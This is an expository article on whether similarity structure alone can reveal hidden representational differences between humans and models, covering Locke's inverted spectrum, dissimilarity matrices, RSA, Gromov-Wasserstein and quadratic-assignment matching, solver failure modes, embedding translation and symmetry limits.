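# Can similarity structure alone reveal hidden differences between human and model representations?

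## Similarity structures, labels and the inverted spectrum

The inverted spectrum is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind in which two people both call ripe tomatoes red and grass green, but tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. Neither has any reason to notice, because both learned the word "red" from the same sort of objects. They both use the labels correctly without representing the labelled things in the same way, though the two usually seem to go together.

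In the second book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet produced in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both could sort flowers by colour equally well. Locke thought that nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot move into another man's body to see what appearances arise there. He nevertheless thought that people's ideas are very nearly alike, and said that there were many reasons for thinking so, but declined to give them.

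Later philosophers made the swap more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) arranges the hues in a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow, and turns the circle by 180 degrees, so that every hue takes the place of its opposite. If the circle is perfectly even, any two hues stay as far apart as they were before. It is disputed whether human colour experience is even enough for such a swap to go unnoticed.

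Locke considered only naming and sorting, but people can also judge how similar colours are. Most will say, for instance, that orange is closer to red than to blue. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped, with all the others unchanged, would name every colour correctly but give odd answers about which colours resemble which. The relations among a person's experiences may therefore reveal differences that naming does not.

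A version of the puzzle arises for artificial neural networks. A language model may name colours as people do, and an image classifier may sort photographs into the same categories as people, but this does not make it clear that either represents colours or objects as people do. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, trace the study of whether people share representations back to Locke and treat people, animals and machines within one framework. A hidden divergence is a systematic difference in representation that does not show in the behavioural tests given. An investigator can look inside a network, unlike the minds of Locke's two men, but must still work out what to look for.

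### From items to a dissimilarity matrix

A similarity structure is the pattern of how similar a system treats the items in a set as being, regardless of what the items are called. A dissimilarity matrix records this pattern in a square table with one row and one column for each item. The entry d(i, j) is the difference between items i and j for that system. Usually the diagonal holds zeros, because an item does not differ from itself, and d(i, j) equals d(j, i), so a matrix for n items has n(n − 1)/2 informative numbers. Here is a matrix for an invented observer, Anna, who rates four colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different).

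| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| **Orange** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **Green** | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **Blue** | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The direct way to fill in such a table is to ask for ratings. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used this 0-to-7 scale for 93 colours and averaged participants' ratings of each pair. They also asked language models the same kind of question, with each colour written as a code. The number of ratings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 93 colours make 4,278 pairs of different colours. Researchers therefore often pool many people's ratings, and the resulting structure describes the group rather than any one person in it.

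Ratings also depend on how people use a numerical scale. Odd-one-out choices avoid this. The participant sees three items and picks the one that fits least, implicitly judging the other two to be the most similar pair. Researchers can measure a pair's similarity as the share of trials containing both items in which participants picked the third. The dissimilarity is one minus that share. The number of triplets grows even faster than the number of pairs (93 items make 129,766 triplets), so for a large set researchers collect choices for a sample of triplets and fit a model to them.

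Similarity can also be measured from other kinds of choice. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave language models a cue word with 16 candidates and asked for the two most closely related to the cue. Testing one cue against the whole vocabulary of 5,000 nouns took 313 trials. The researchers recorded the model's choices for each cue as a row of counts. They gave less weight to words that the model chose for nearly every cue, then measured the similarity of two cues by the cosine of the angle between their rows. Two words are similar on this measure when the model makes similar choices for them, whether or not it ever picked one as a match for the other.

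With brain recordings nobody has to judge anything. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the procedure. A scanner or a set of electrodes measures activity at many locations while a person or animal perceives an item, and the list of measured values is the activity pattern for that item. The dissimilarity of two items is a distance between their patterns. A popular choice is the correlation distance,

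d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two patterns and r is their Pearson correlation across locations. The choice of distance affects the structure that comes out. If two patterns have the same profile but one is twice as strong, their correlation distance is zero, while their Euclidean distance (the ordinary straight-line distance) is not.

The same method works for a neural network, with the activations of its units in place of the brain measurements. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) applies the same formula to the layers of audio models and to voxels, the small volumes into which a brain scan divides the brain. A network involves extra choices, because each layer has its own matrix and, in a language model, the activations for a word depend on the surrounding text. Schiekiera and colleagues extracted activations for their nouns in four ways, which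 included averaging over 50 ordinary sentences and using a single prompt that asked for the word's meaning. They also subtracted the average vector before comparing words, because the activation vectors of language models lie in a narrow cone and can look similar whatever the words are. A model therefore has many similarity structures, and a result about "the" structure of a model holds for one layer, one kind of input and one measure of distance.

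An embedding gives each item a position in a space, so that distances represent dissimilarities. A network's activations are already such positions, but researchers have to infer positions from similarity judgments. The classic method is multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of dissimilarities and searches for an arrangement of points, usually in few dimensions, whose distances fit the table as well as possible. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) apply this method to the similarity ratings that language models gave for pitches, consonants and colours.

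Some studies fit an embedding to people's judgments and then compute a dissimilarity matrix from the embedding. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, fitted points in 20 dimensions to pooled colour ratings and then filled their dissimilarity matrix with the Euclidean distances between the points. This method gives an estimate even for pairs with few ratings, but it imposes constraints that human judgments need not satisfy. For example, the Euclidean distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A.

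The coordinates of an embedding can't be compared directly between systems. Rotating or reflecting all the points together changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, so the first coordinate in one person's embedding has no particular counterpart in another's. This makes the matrix of pairwise distances the natural thing to compare.

### Labelled comparison

The standard way to compare two matrices is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted to test models of the brain against recordings, but a model's units do not correspond one to one to neurons or voxels. Comparing matrices removes the need for that correspondence, because two systems given the same items yield matrices of the same size with their rows in the same order, however many units or voxels each has.

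RSA takes the entries above the diagonal of each matrix, writes them out as two lists and correlates the lists:

ρ = corr( d_A(i, j), d_B(i, j) ), over all pairs with i < j.

The comparison uses only the upper half of each table, because the lower half repeats it and the zeros on the diagonal would make any two systems look more alike than they are. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which measures only how well the two systems agree on the order of the pairs from most similar to most different. We seldom have reason to expect that a difference twice as large in a model will also be twice as large in a brain scan.

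A correlation also needs reference points for comparison. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which uses RSA to relate language and vision models to brain activity and to similarity judgments, provides two. One is the correlation that remains after shuffling the stimulus labels, repeated 1,000 times. The other is a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given how much the participants differ from one another.

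The shuffling shows how much RSA depends on the labels. RSA is a labelled comparison. It compares the entry for red and orange in one matrix with the entry for red and orange in the other, assuming that each item corresponds to itself. That assumption is right for many purposes. A neuroscientist who asks whether a brain region and a model represent the same photographs similarly has no reason to pair a photograph of a dog with one of a hammer.

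The assumption presupposes an answer to Locke's question. Suppose that a second observer, Ben, has Anna's structure except that red and green have changed places. Anna's six ratings, read row by row above the diagonal, are 1, 6, 5, 4, 7 and 3. Ben's are 4, 6, 3, 1, 7 and 5. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.54, and from that figure alone an investigator would conclude that Anna and Ben see colours in a partly similar way. But if we pair Anna's red with Ben's green and her green with his red, all six ratings agree. The structures are identical, and the correlation was lower only because the first comparison paired red with red and green with green.

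Kawakita and colleagues make this objection in their 2025 study. They argue that nothing guarantees that one stimulus evokes corresponding experiences in two people, and that one person's red might correspond to another's green, or to something between the other's orange and pink. They therefore use label-free matching, also called unsupervised alignment, which works out which item in one structure corresponds to which in the other from the pairwise differences alone. They use the labels only afterwards, to check the result. Their 2024 paper also objects that a high correlation in a labelled comparison may reflect only broad categories. If both systems put animals near animals and tools near tools, the lists will correlate well even if the systems disagree about which animals are alike.

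### Naming, similarity judgments and activations

Research on whether a model "represents things as people do" draws on task behaviour, similarity judgments and internal activations. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

Task behaviour means the answers a system gives when it names, sorts or chooses. Marjieh and colleagues collected both task behaviour and similarity judgments from the same family of language models. In one study the models chose a name for each colour from a list of 15, and in another they rated pairs of colours for similarity. Two systems could agree on the names and still differ widely in their similarity ratings, because a single name covers many shades, and systems that both say "green" may differ in how close they place green to blue.

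Similarity judgments, though, are behaviour too. When Ben says that red and orange are rather different, his answer is observable, and it reveals the swap in his colours that a naming test missed. A structure built from similarity judgments can therefore reveal differences that naming tests miss, but it cannot reveal a difference that doesn't affect any answer.

It is also uncertain what the judgments measure. Kawakita and colleagues warn in the 2025 study that the judgments may reflect concepts and other knowledge as well as experience. For example, knowing that orange paint comes from mixing red and yellow might affect how someone rates those colours. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, doubt that such data reveal anything about qualia. A language model's ratings may instead reproduce what people have written about colours, and Marjieh and colleagues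 use such ratings to estimate how much one can recover about perception from language.

A system's readout turns its internal representation into an answer or action. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that two systems with different representations and different readouts can produce exactly the same output, much as two sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different steps. If the outputs differ, though, the representations or the readouts must differ somewhere. Activations come before the readout, so a similarity structure built from them can expose a difference that has not appeared in naming or ratings.

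Similarity structure alone cannot show that a difference between two networks matters to the system, because the readout may ignore the features on which they differ. Schiekiera and colleagues compare the structure of a model's choices with the structure of its activations, which no one can do as directly for a person. They caution that even a close fit would not prove that the activations cause the choices.

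In people, brain recordings have to replace activations, and they are coarse because one voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons. It therefore makes sense to keep the sources of similarity data separate, even within one person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) builds separate matrices for each participant from measured brain responses, from the participant's own judgments and from models that predict the brain responses.

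We can now test a form of Locke's doubt. We can take the dissimilarity matrices of two systems, remove the names from the rows and columns, and look for the pairing of items that makes the differences agree best. Whether the result can show that the systems represent the items differently, even though they give the same answers, depends partly on the shape of the similarity structure. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) observes that any pairing found this way inherits the symmetries of the items' geometry. If some rearrangement of the colours leaves every pairwise difference unchanged, comparing the matrices cannot distinguish it from the original arrangement, and an inversion of that kind would remain as hidden as Locke supposed.

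## How two structures are matched without labels

Label-free matching starts from only two dissimilarity matrices, one for each system. For example, suppose one system has items A, B and C, with dissimilarities AB = 2, AC = 3 and BC = 4. Another has items P, Q and R, with PQ = 4, PR = 2 and QR = 3. We don't know which item in the first system corresponds to which in the second.

The items can be paired in six ways, and each pairing also pairs up the differences. If A goes with P, B with Q and C with R, then AB corresponds to PQ, AC to PR and BC to QR. To measure the mismatch, we subtract each difference from its counterpart, square the results and add them, which gives (2 − 4)² + (3 − 2)² + (4 − 3)² = 6. If instead A goes with R, B with P and C with Q, all three differences agree and the mismatch is 0.

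| Partners of A, B, C | In place of AB = 2 | In place of AC = 3 | In place of BC = 4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| P, R, Q | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Q, P, R | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Q, R, P | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| R, P, Q | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| R, Q, P | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Only one pairing gives a sum of squares of zero, so here the differences alone determine which item corresponds to which. The sum cannot be negative, so we can stop searching once we find that pairing. Real matrices contain noise and almost never agree exactly. Their best pairing then has a sum above zero, and we cannot tell from that sum alone that no other pairing is better.

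### Quadratic assignment

We can pair n items with n others in n! ways. Ten items allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough for a computer to try them all. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) does this for ten classes of images. The 93 colours of the previous section allow about 10¹⁴⁴ pairings. A computer testing a billion billion of them every second would need about 10¹²⁶ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

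The number of possible pairings only partly explains why matching is hard. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) starts from the linear assignment problem, in which a manager assigns n tasks to n workers, one each, and knows what each worker would charge for each task. This problem too has n! possible solutions, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the cheapest in a number of steps that grows only as n³. This works because what a worker charges for a task doesn't depend on which tasks the others get.

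In matching two structures it does depend on the others. We cannot say whether R is a good partner for A until we know where B and C go, because every term in the cost involves two items from each system. This makes it a quadratic assignment problem: find the pairing π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ ( D(i, j) − D′(π(i), π(j)) )²,

where D and D′ are the two matrices and π(i) is the partner of item i. Quadratic assignment is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of n. Some instances are still easy, and researchers have many methods that often find a good pairing. Most of the work on label-free matching of perception and concepts uses one that gives up strict one-to-one pairing.

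### The Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance replaces the pairing with a table of weights Γ, the transport plan:

GW(D, D′) = min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl, summed over all i, j, k and l.

Here i and j are items in the first structure, and k and l are items in the second. Γ_ik is the weight the plan gives to pairing i with k. The gap between D_ij and D′_kl is multiplied by Γ_ik Γ_jl, so it counts heavily only if the plan pairs i with k and j with l. For n items on each side, every row and column of Γ normally adds up to 1/n, so that every item has the same total weight. Kawakita and colleagues used this method for colours in their 2024 study and interpreted each weight as the "probability" that one colour corresponds to another. They first rescaled both matrices to run from 0 to 1 so that a difference in numerical scale alone would not make the two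 systems look different.

The term "transport" comes from Gaspard Monge's 1781 problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least effort. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed a pile to be split among several holes, and a transport plan can likewise divide an item's weight among several partners. Seyedi and colleagues point out that matching two structures this way is still NP-hard in general. But a plan can be adjusted in small steps, so a computer can start with a poor one and improve it.

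In the three-item example, the right plan puts 1/3 in the cells A–R, B–P and C–Q and zero everywhere else, and its GW cost is 0. An uninformative plan would put 1/9 in all nine cells. Its cost is about 4.89 because it compares every difference in one structure with every difference in the other, including the zeros on the diagonals.

Most solvers add a reward for spreading the weights out. They minimise

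Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl − ε H(Γ),

where H(Γ) = −Σ Γ_ik log Γ_ik is the entropy of the plan, which is highest when all the weights are equal. The number ε sets the size of the reward. In the example, the even plan has an entropy of log 9 and the right plan has log 3, so the even plan scores better as soon as ε exceeds about 4.45. With a very small ε the reward hardly matters and we are back with the original problem.

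The reward makes each step of the search quick to compute. *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods* (Marks, Rioux and Passeggeri, 2026) describes the usual algorithm, mirror descent. Each step calculates the cost of sending each item i to each item k if everything else stays where the current plan puts it. This gives an ordinary transport problem, in which each cost depends on only one pairing. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the entropic version of this problem by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until they have the right sums. The solution becomes the new plan, and the step repeats until the plan stops changing.

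### Local optima and restarts

The algorithm may stop at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves even though a quite different plan would match the two structures better. The result depends on the starting plan and on ε, so researchers run the algorithm many times. Kawakita and colleagues used 500 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.1, each with a random starting plan. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which compares vision models with human judgments of objects, also uses 500 values, but from a narrower range, 0.0001 to 0.001. A sampler chooses them, trying more values near those that have worked well. Seyedi and colleagues found that a solver with several starting points came consistently close to the optimum on standard assignment problems.

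From the 500 plans, the researchers keep the one with the lowest GW distance. They leave out the entropy term because its size depends on ε, which differs from run to run. It is just as important not to use the labels at this stage. Searching 500 plans for the one that pairs the most colours with themselves would overstate how well the structures can be matched without labels.

Only then do the labels come in. If both matrices list the items in the same order, item i counts as a match when Γ_ii is the largest weight in row i, and

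matching rate = (number of matched items) / n.

The top-1 rate is the share of items whose own counterpart has the largest weight in their row, and the top-5 rate is the share whose counterpart is among the five largest. For 93 colours, guessing would give a top-1 rate of 1/93, or 1.08%, and a top-5 rate of about 5.4%. One more or one fewer matched colour changes the top-1 rate by about a percentage point, so small differences between two rates mean little.

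The top-1 rate counts all errors equally. A plan that matches every shade to its nearest neighbour scores zero, as does one that matches every shade to its opposite. When Kawakita and colleagues matched the language model GPT-3.5 to people with typical colour vision, only 11 of the 93 colours matched correctly, but most of the others were paired with similar colours. Xu and Kanan, in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, therefore prefer to measure displacement, or how far the pairing moves items from their true places. In their matches of 93 colours, the solver always swapped at least one pair of near-identical shades, so it never recovered the whole pairing exactly, even when the displacement was small.

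### How entropic solvers fail

Entropic solvers can fail when ε is too small or too large. Sinkhorn's algorithm uses exponentials of the cost divided by −ε. If ε is very small, these numbers can become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. A plan made of zeros has a GW distance of zero, because every term in the sum contains a zero weight, so the selection rule can pick this failed plan. If ε is too large, the plan is uniform and gives every possible match equal weight.

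Normally there is a usable range between these extremes, but Xu and Kanan found none when they matched sets of nine colours. Below an ε of about 0.001, the plan vanished while the software reported a perfect distance of zero. Above it, the weights were exactly equal. Running the solver many times and keeping the lowest distance made matters worse, because this selected the runs in which the plan vanished. They switched to a solver without the entropy term. Someone using an entropic solver on a small set can detect a vanished plan by checking that each row still adds up to 1/n, and equal weights by checking whether any weight in a row stands out.

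The algorithm may also never converge. Marks and colleagues reconstructed an example with two clouds of 15 points, in which the difference between two points was their distance raised to the sixth power. With ε = 0.01, mirror descent alternated between two plans for as long as it ran. With ε = 0.1, it converged. The alternation is easy to detect by comparing each plan with the one two steps earlier, because these become identical while successive plans stay different.

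Their remedy is to move only part of the way to the new plan by averaging it with the old one. They prove that this converges for any kind of dissimilarity if the steps are small enough. The steps the proof requires are too small to be practical, so they used larger, fixed steps in their experiments. On a harder problem with sixth-power distances, mirror descent converged in none of ten runs, while the averaged version, with equal weight on the old and new plans, converged in nine. The dual gradient method, which takes more exact steps, converged in all ten but took 106 seconds on average, compared with less than five.

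Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, prove that the standard Gromov-Wasserstein algorithm lowers its objective at every step if both dissimilarity matrices come from a class that includes many common dissimilarities, such as ordinary and squared Euclidean distances. Distances between points in an embedding belong to this class. Averaged similarity ratings may not, so a researcher who uses raw ratings cannot rely on the proof. Their solver alternates between aligning the two sets of points with a linear map and finding the transport plan for that alignment. It can match shapes with more than 100,000 points in minutes.

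These proofs concern convergence, and a solver can converge to a poor plan. Houry and colleagues matched a figure with raised arms to the same figure running. From 500 random starts, they found 25 different local optima, most of which swapped parts of the body. The correct match had the lowest objective value, and more starts reached it than any other optimum, but a single run might well have missed it.

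The standard formulation also requires every item to be matched. If one system has items with no counterpart in the other, their weight must still be assigned somewhere, which can cause other items to be mismatched. "Unbalanced" versions of GW let a plan leave some weight unmatched. *A Unified Dual Method for Matching Problems* (2026) presents a solver for these versions that converged in every configuration tried, on inputs for which a standard balanced solver gave badly distorted matches.

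### Proving that a pairing is the best

None of these solvers can confirm that it has found the global optimum. Peter Hahn and Thomas Grant published a method in 1998 that can do so for moderately small sets, and Schnaus and colleagues adapted it to match images to words. The method takes two matrices of pairwise similarities and returns a strict one-to-one pairing, along with a lower bound on the mismatch of any possible pairing.

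Suppose we pair item i with item k. Every other item must still be paired, and each choice adds some mismatch with the pair i and k. Finding the smallest possible total of these mismatches is a linear assignment problem, which is easy to solve. The solver computes this minimum for every possible pair i and k and enters it in a table. Any complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and column of the table, so solving another linear assignment problem gives an amount of mismatch that every complete pairing must include. The solver adds this amount to the lower bound, redistributes the mismatch left in the table among the terms it came from, and repeats the process until the bound stops rising. If a pairing's total mismatch equals the bound, that pairing is optimal.

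The original method was designed to produce the bound, and Schnaus and colleagues adapted it to search for good pairings as well. They start from the best of 100 runs of two quicker methods and calculate the true mismatch of every pairing the linear assignments produce. They also noticed that the usual measures of mismatch can be split into a part for each matrix. This "factorised" form needs memory that grows as N³ instead of N⁴.

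They compared solvers on ten classes of images, for which they had found the optimum by trying every pairing. FAQ, MPOpt and Gurobi are existing solvers for this kind of problem, and Gurobi is commercial.

| Method | Classes matched correctly | Mean cost | Runs that reached the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 6.5% | 1.81 | 0% |
| Entropic GW | 33.5% | 1.31 | 0% |
| FAQ | 38.0% | 0.55 | 0% |
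| MPOpt | 94.0% | 0.33 | 90% |
| Gurobi | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Factorised Hahn-Grant | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |

FAQ closed more than four fifths of the gap in objective value between a random pairing and the best one, yet it matched only 38% of the classes correctly. A pairing can therefore have a nearly optimal objective value and still be mostly wrong, and a low matching rate from a local solver is weak evidence that two structures differ. Entropic GW can do better than this. Kawakita and colleagues used it to match 85 of 93 colours in one comparison.

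Proving that a pairing is optimal becomes slow as the number of items, N, grows. The number of steps in each round grows as N⁵, so a round with 93 items takes about 68 times as long as one with 40. On sets chosen so that the two structures agreed well, the solver proved its pairings optimal up to 40 classes, while Gurobi gave no answer within an hour and a half for sets of more than 40 classes. At around 100 classes, a wide gap remained between the bound and the best pairing found. The solver reports both numbers, so users can see when it has not proved a pairing optimal.

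### Translating between spaces with no shared items

The methods described so far assume that most items in one structure have a counterpart in the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They used two text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors. Each model processed a different set of a million passages, so no vector in one collection had a true partner in the other. Their method, vec2vec, uses the two collections to produce a translator, a function that takes a vector from the first model and estimates the vector the second model would have given the same text.

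The translator is a neural network with three parts. An adapter maps a vector from its own space into a shared one, a common network processes it there, and another adapter maps the result into the target space. During training, networks called discriminators learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that they misclassify. This adversarial training makes the distribution of translated vectors resemble that of real ones, but it doesn't guarantee that each text is mapped to the right place, so passages about cooking might land where passages about law belong.

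Three other penalties narrow this down. The reconstruction penalty requires that a vector sent into the shared space and straight back come out unchanged. Cycle consistency requires the same of a vector translated into the other model's space and back. Cycle consistency alone would allow the translation to swap cooking and law, as long as the return trip undid the swap. The third penalty uses similarity structure by keeping the pairwise relations among the vectors consistent before and after translation. When Jha and colleagues removed the pairwise penalty for one pair of models, the share of passages whose translation landed closest to the correct vector fell from 91% to about zero. Removing cycle consistency, or the discriminators in the shared space, had the same effect.

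Adversarial training is unstable, so the researchers had to train from several starting points and keep the best result. It also needs a lot of data. With 50,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, the top-1 rate for the same pair was 81%, and with 10,000 it was 1%.

Translated vectors may be close to their targets even when the translation has failed. Translating from GTE to GTR, both text models, gave an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to the correct vectors, as did translating to GTE from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. But the correct vector's average rank among 8,192 candidates was 2.64 for GTE to GTR and 2,679 for CLIP to GTE, not very far from the 4,096 that guessing would give. If the vectors lie in a narrow cone, even the wrong ones will be close. The correct vector's rank is a better measure, but computing it requires knowing the true pairs.

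In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) replaced the adversarial training with steps much closer to the three-item example. The input is again two collections of vectors from different texts, and the output is a linear map. Dar groups the vectors in each space into 20 clusters, assuming that the same broad themes will appear in both collections. The similarities between cluster centres form a small matrix for each space, and matching the two matrices is a quadratic assignment problem with 20 items. A simple solver swaps partners whenever that improves the match. Dar runs it 30 times and keeps the best result.

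Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times because a single run is unreliable. Each text gets a list of its similarities to all the matched centres, and these lists are comparable across the two spaces. For every vector in the first space, the method finds the 50 vectors in the second with the most similar lists and takes their average as a provisional partner. It fits a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings these vectors as close as possible to their provisional partners. It then uses the rotation to find better partners, fits a new rotation to them, and repeats this for 50 to 100 rounds. A last step corrects the resulting map with a finer set of clusters.

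With 60,000 sentences, this takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. In the 20 translations Dar tested, 96% to 100% of sentences landed closest to their correct counterparts. The method sometimes found a worse map between GTE and GTR, which lowered that share to about 90%. Using 30 clusters made this less common but did not eliminate it.

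Rotations preserve distances, so a map that is close to a rotation can only work if the two structures are already nearly the same. The translator in vec2vec is more flexible and can change the geometry, as Dar notes. A good vec2vec translation is therefore weaker evidence that two models share a similarity structure.

### Failed searches and wrong optima

A low matching rate may mean that the solver missed the pairing that minimizes its objective, or that it found that pairing but the pairing disagrees with the labels. The first result is informative about the solver, and only the second is informative about the two structures.

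If labels are available for checking, we can compute the mismatch that the solver minimises for the pairing of each item with itself, and compare it with the mismatch for the pairing the solver found. If the labelled pairing has the smaller mismatch, the search failed. If it has the larger one, a longer search will not recover the labelled pairing, because a better pairing already exists. For Anna and Ben from the previous section, pairing their colours by name gives a mismatch of 26, counting each pair of colours once, and exchanging red and green reduces it to 0. Even a perfect solver would therefore have a matching rate of only 50%. The test should come after the matching, because a solver that started from the labelled pairing would be using the labels.

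Trying every pairing also shows whether errors come from the search or from the structures themselves. Schnaus and colleagues matched one vision model to a language model with 80% accuracy on ten classes. Because they had found the pairing that best aligned the two structures, the remaining errors reflect differences between them.

For larger sets, one can restart the solver more times and see whether the result improves. Xu and Kanan raised the number of restarts from 5 to 320 on the same data. For people's judgments of nine colours, the share of runs that recovered the whole pairing rose from 62% to 100%, and for 93 colours the displacement fell from 0.155 to 0.052. Those errors had come from too little searching. For nine artificial points spaced evenly round a ring, the displacement barely changed, from 0.638 to 0.623. The solver had found a pairing with a mismatch of exactly zero every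 time, but an evenly spaced ring has many such pairings, and only one agrees with the labels.

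## What a match can show: relabelling, distortion and symmetry

Even when the solver has found the best pairing, a low matching rate can come from a relabelling, a distortion or, as on the evenly spaced ring, a symmetry. In a relabelling, the two systems have the same structure, but different items occupy its positions. In a distortion, the structures differ, so some mismatch remains however we pair the items.

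Suppose an observer sees four grey patches, A, B, C and D, from darkest to lightest, and the dissimilarities between them are the distances between the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line. The table gives these distances and those for two other observers. The second observer has A and D swapped, with A at 7 and D at 0. The third differs from the first only in the position of C, which is at 2.

| Pair | First observer | A and D exchanged | C moved to 2 |
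|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| AC | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| AD | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| BC | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| BD | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| CD | 4 | 3 | 5 |

### Relabelling

The RSA correlation between the first observer's distances and those of the observer with A and D exchanged is about 0.03, whether we use the distances themselves or their ranks. From this correlation alone, we would conclude that the two observers have nothing in common.

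The usual significance test, which compares a correlation with those from shuffled labels, leads to the same conclusion. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques*, for example, counts a correlation as significant if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. The labels of our four patches can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten of these give a correlation of at least 0.03, so the result is far from significant. But shuffling a matrix's labels produces relabelled copies of it, and the test treats those copies as examples of unrelated structures. It therefore can't distinguish a relabelled copy from an unrelated structure.

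Label-free matching can reveal that patches A and D have exchanged partners. Pairing each patch with itself gives a mismatch of 52 over the six pairs. Pairing A with D, D with A, and B and C with themselves gives 0. No other pairing does as well, because the six distances are all different and each has only one counterpart. The matching rate is 50% because only B and C are paired with themselves. Someone who saw only that rate, and not the mismatch or the exchange, might think the match had half failed.

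### Distortion

For the observer with C at 2, the best pairing matches every patch with itself. Three of the six distances are off by 1, so a mismatch of 3 remains. (The GW objective is then 0.375, because each patch has a weight of 1/4 and the sum counts every pair twice.) The next best pairing swaps A and B and has a mismatch of 7. The matching rate is 100% and the correlation is 0.96, but the structures still differ by the remaining mismatch of 3.

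A larger distortion can also change the pairing. Suppose C moves past B, to 0.4. Matching every patch with itself now leaves a mismatch of 15.48, while exchanging B and C leaves 10.68. We could describe this as C moving a long way, or as B and C exchanging places and then shifting a little. Both descriptions fit the numbers, and the solver selects the exchange only because it leaves less mismatch. Relabelling and distortion are therefore easy to tell apart only when the best pairing leaves almost no mismatch, or when it matches the items with themselves.

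### Symmetry

Suppose the four items are instead at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, in the order A, B, C, D round the edge. The diagonals AC and BD have length √2, or about 1.41. If A and C exchange places, AB becomes CB and AD becomes CD, which are also sides of length 1. The diagonals keep their length too, so the distance matrix is unchanged and the labelled correlation is 1. Pairing each item with itself gives a mismatch of 0, and so does the pairing that would undo the exchange.

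Eight of the 24 pairings have zero mismatch. They are the square's four rotations, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, and its four reflections. The other 16 each match both diagonals with sides and have a mismatch of about 0.69. If a solver returned one of the eight perfect pairings at random, it would match one item in four with itself on average, which is no better than guessing. For example, if the corners are red, yellow, green and blue, in that order, one perfect pairing is a half-turn, which swaps red with green and yellow with blue.

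A symmetry, or automorphism, of a dissimilarity matrix D is a rearrangement σ of the items that leaves every pairwise difference unchanged. The set of all of them is the automorphism group,

Aut(D) = { σ : D(σ(i), σ(j)) = D(i, j) for all i and j }.

The symmetries form a group because applying one after another gives a symmetry, and so does undoing one. Leaving everything in place is always a symmetry, and it is the only one for the grey patches on the line.

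Let L(π) be the mismatch of a pairing π between D and another matrix D′, the same sum of squares that quadratic assignment minimises. If we apply a symmetry σ of D before π, the mismatch does not change:

L(π∘σ) = Σᵢⱼ ( D(i, j) − D′(π(σ(i)), π(σ(j))) )²

= Σᵢⱼ ( D(σ(i), σ(j)) − D′(π(σ(i)), π(σ(j))) )²

= Σₖₗ ( D(k, l) − D′(π(k), π(l)) )² = L(π).

The second line holds because σ is a symmetry. The third replaces σ(i) with k and σ(j) with l. Since σ only reorders the items, k and l run over all of them, just as i and j did.

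Xu and Kanan give this proof in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*. It holds for any D′, even one that is noisy or quite unlike D, and for every pairing, including bad ones, so running the solver longer or measuring the second system more carefully will not help.

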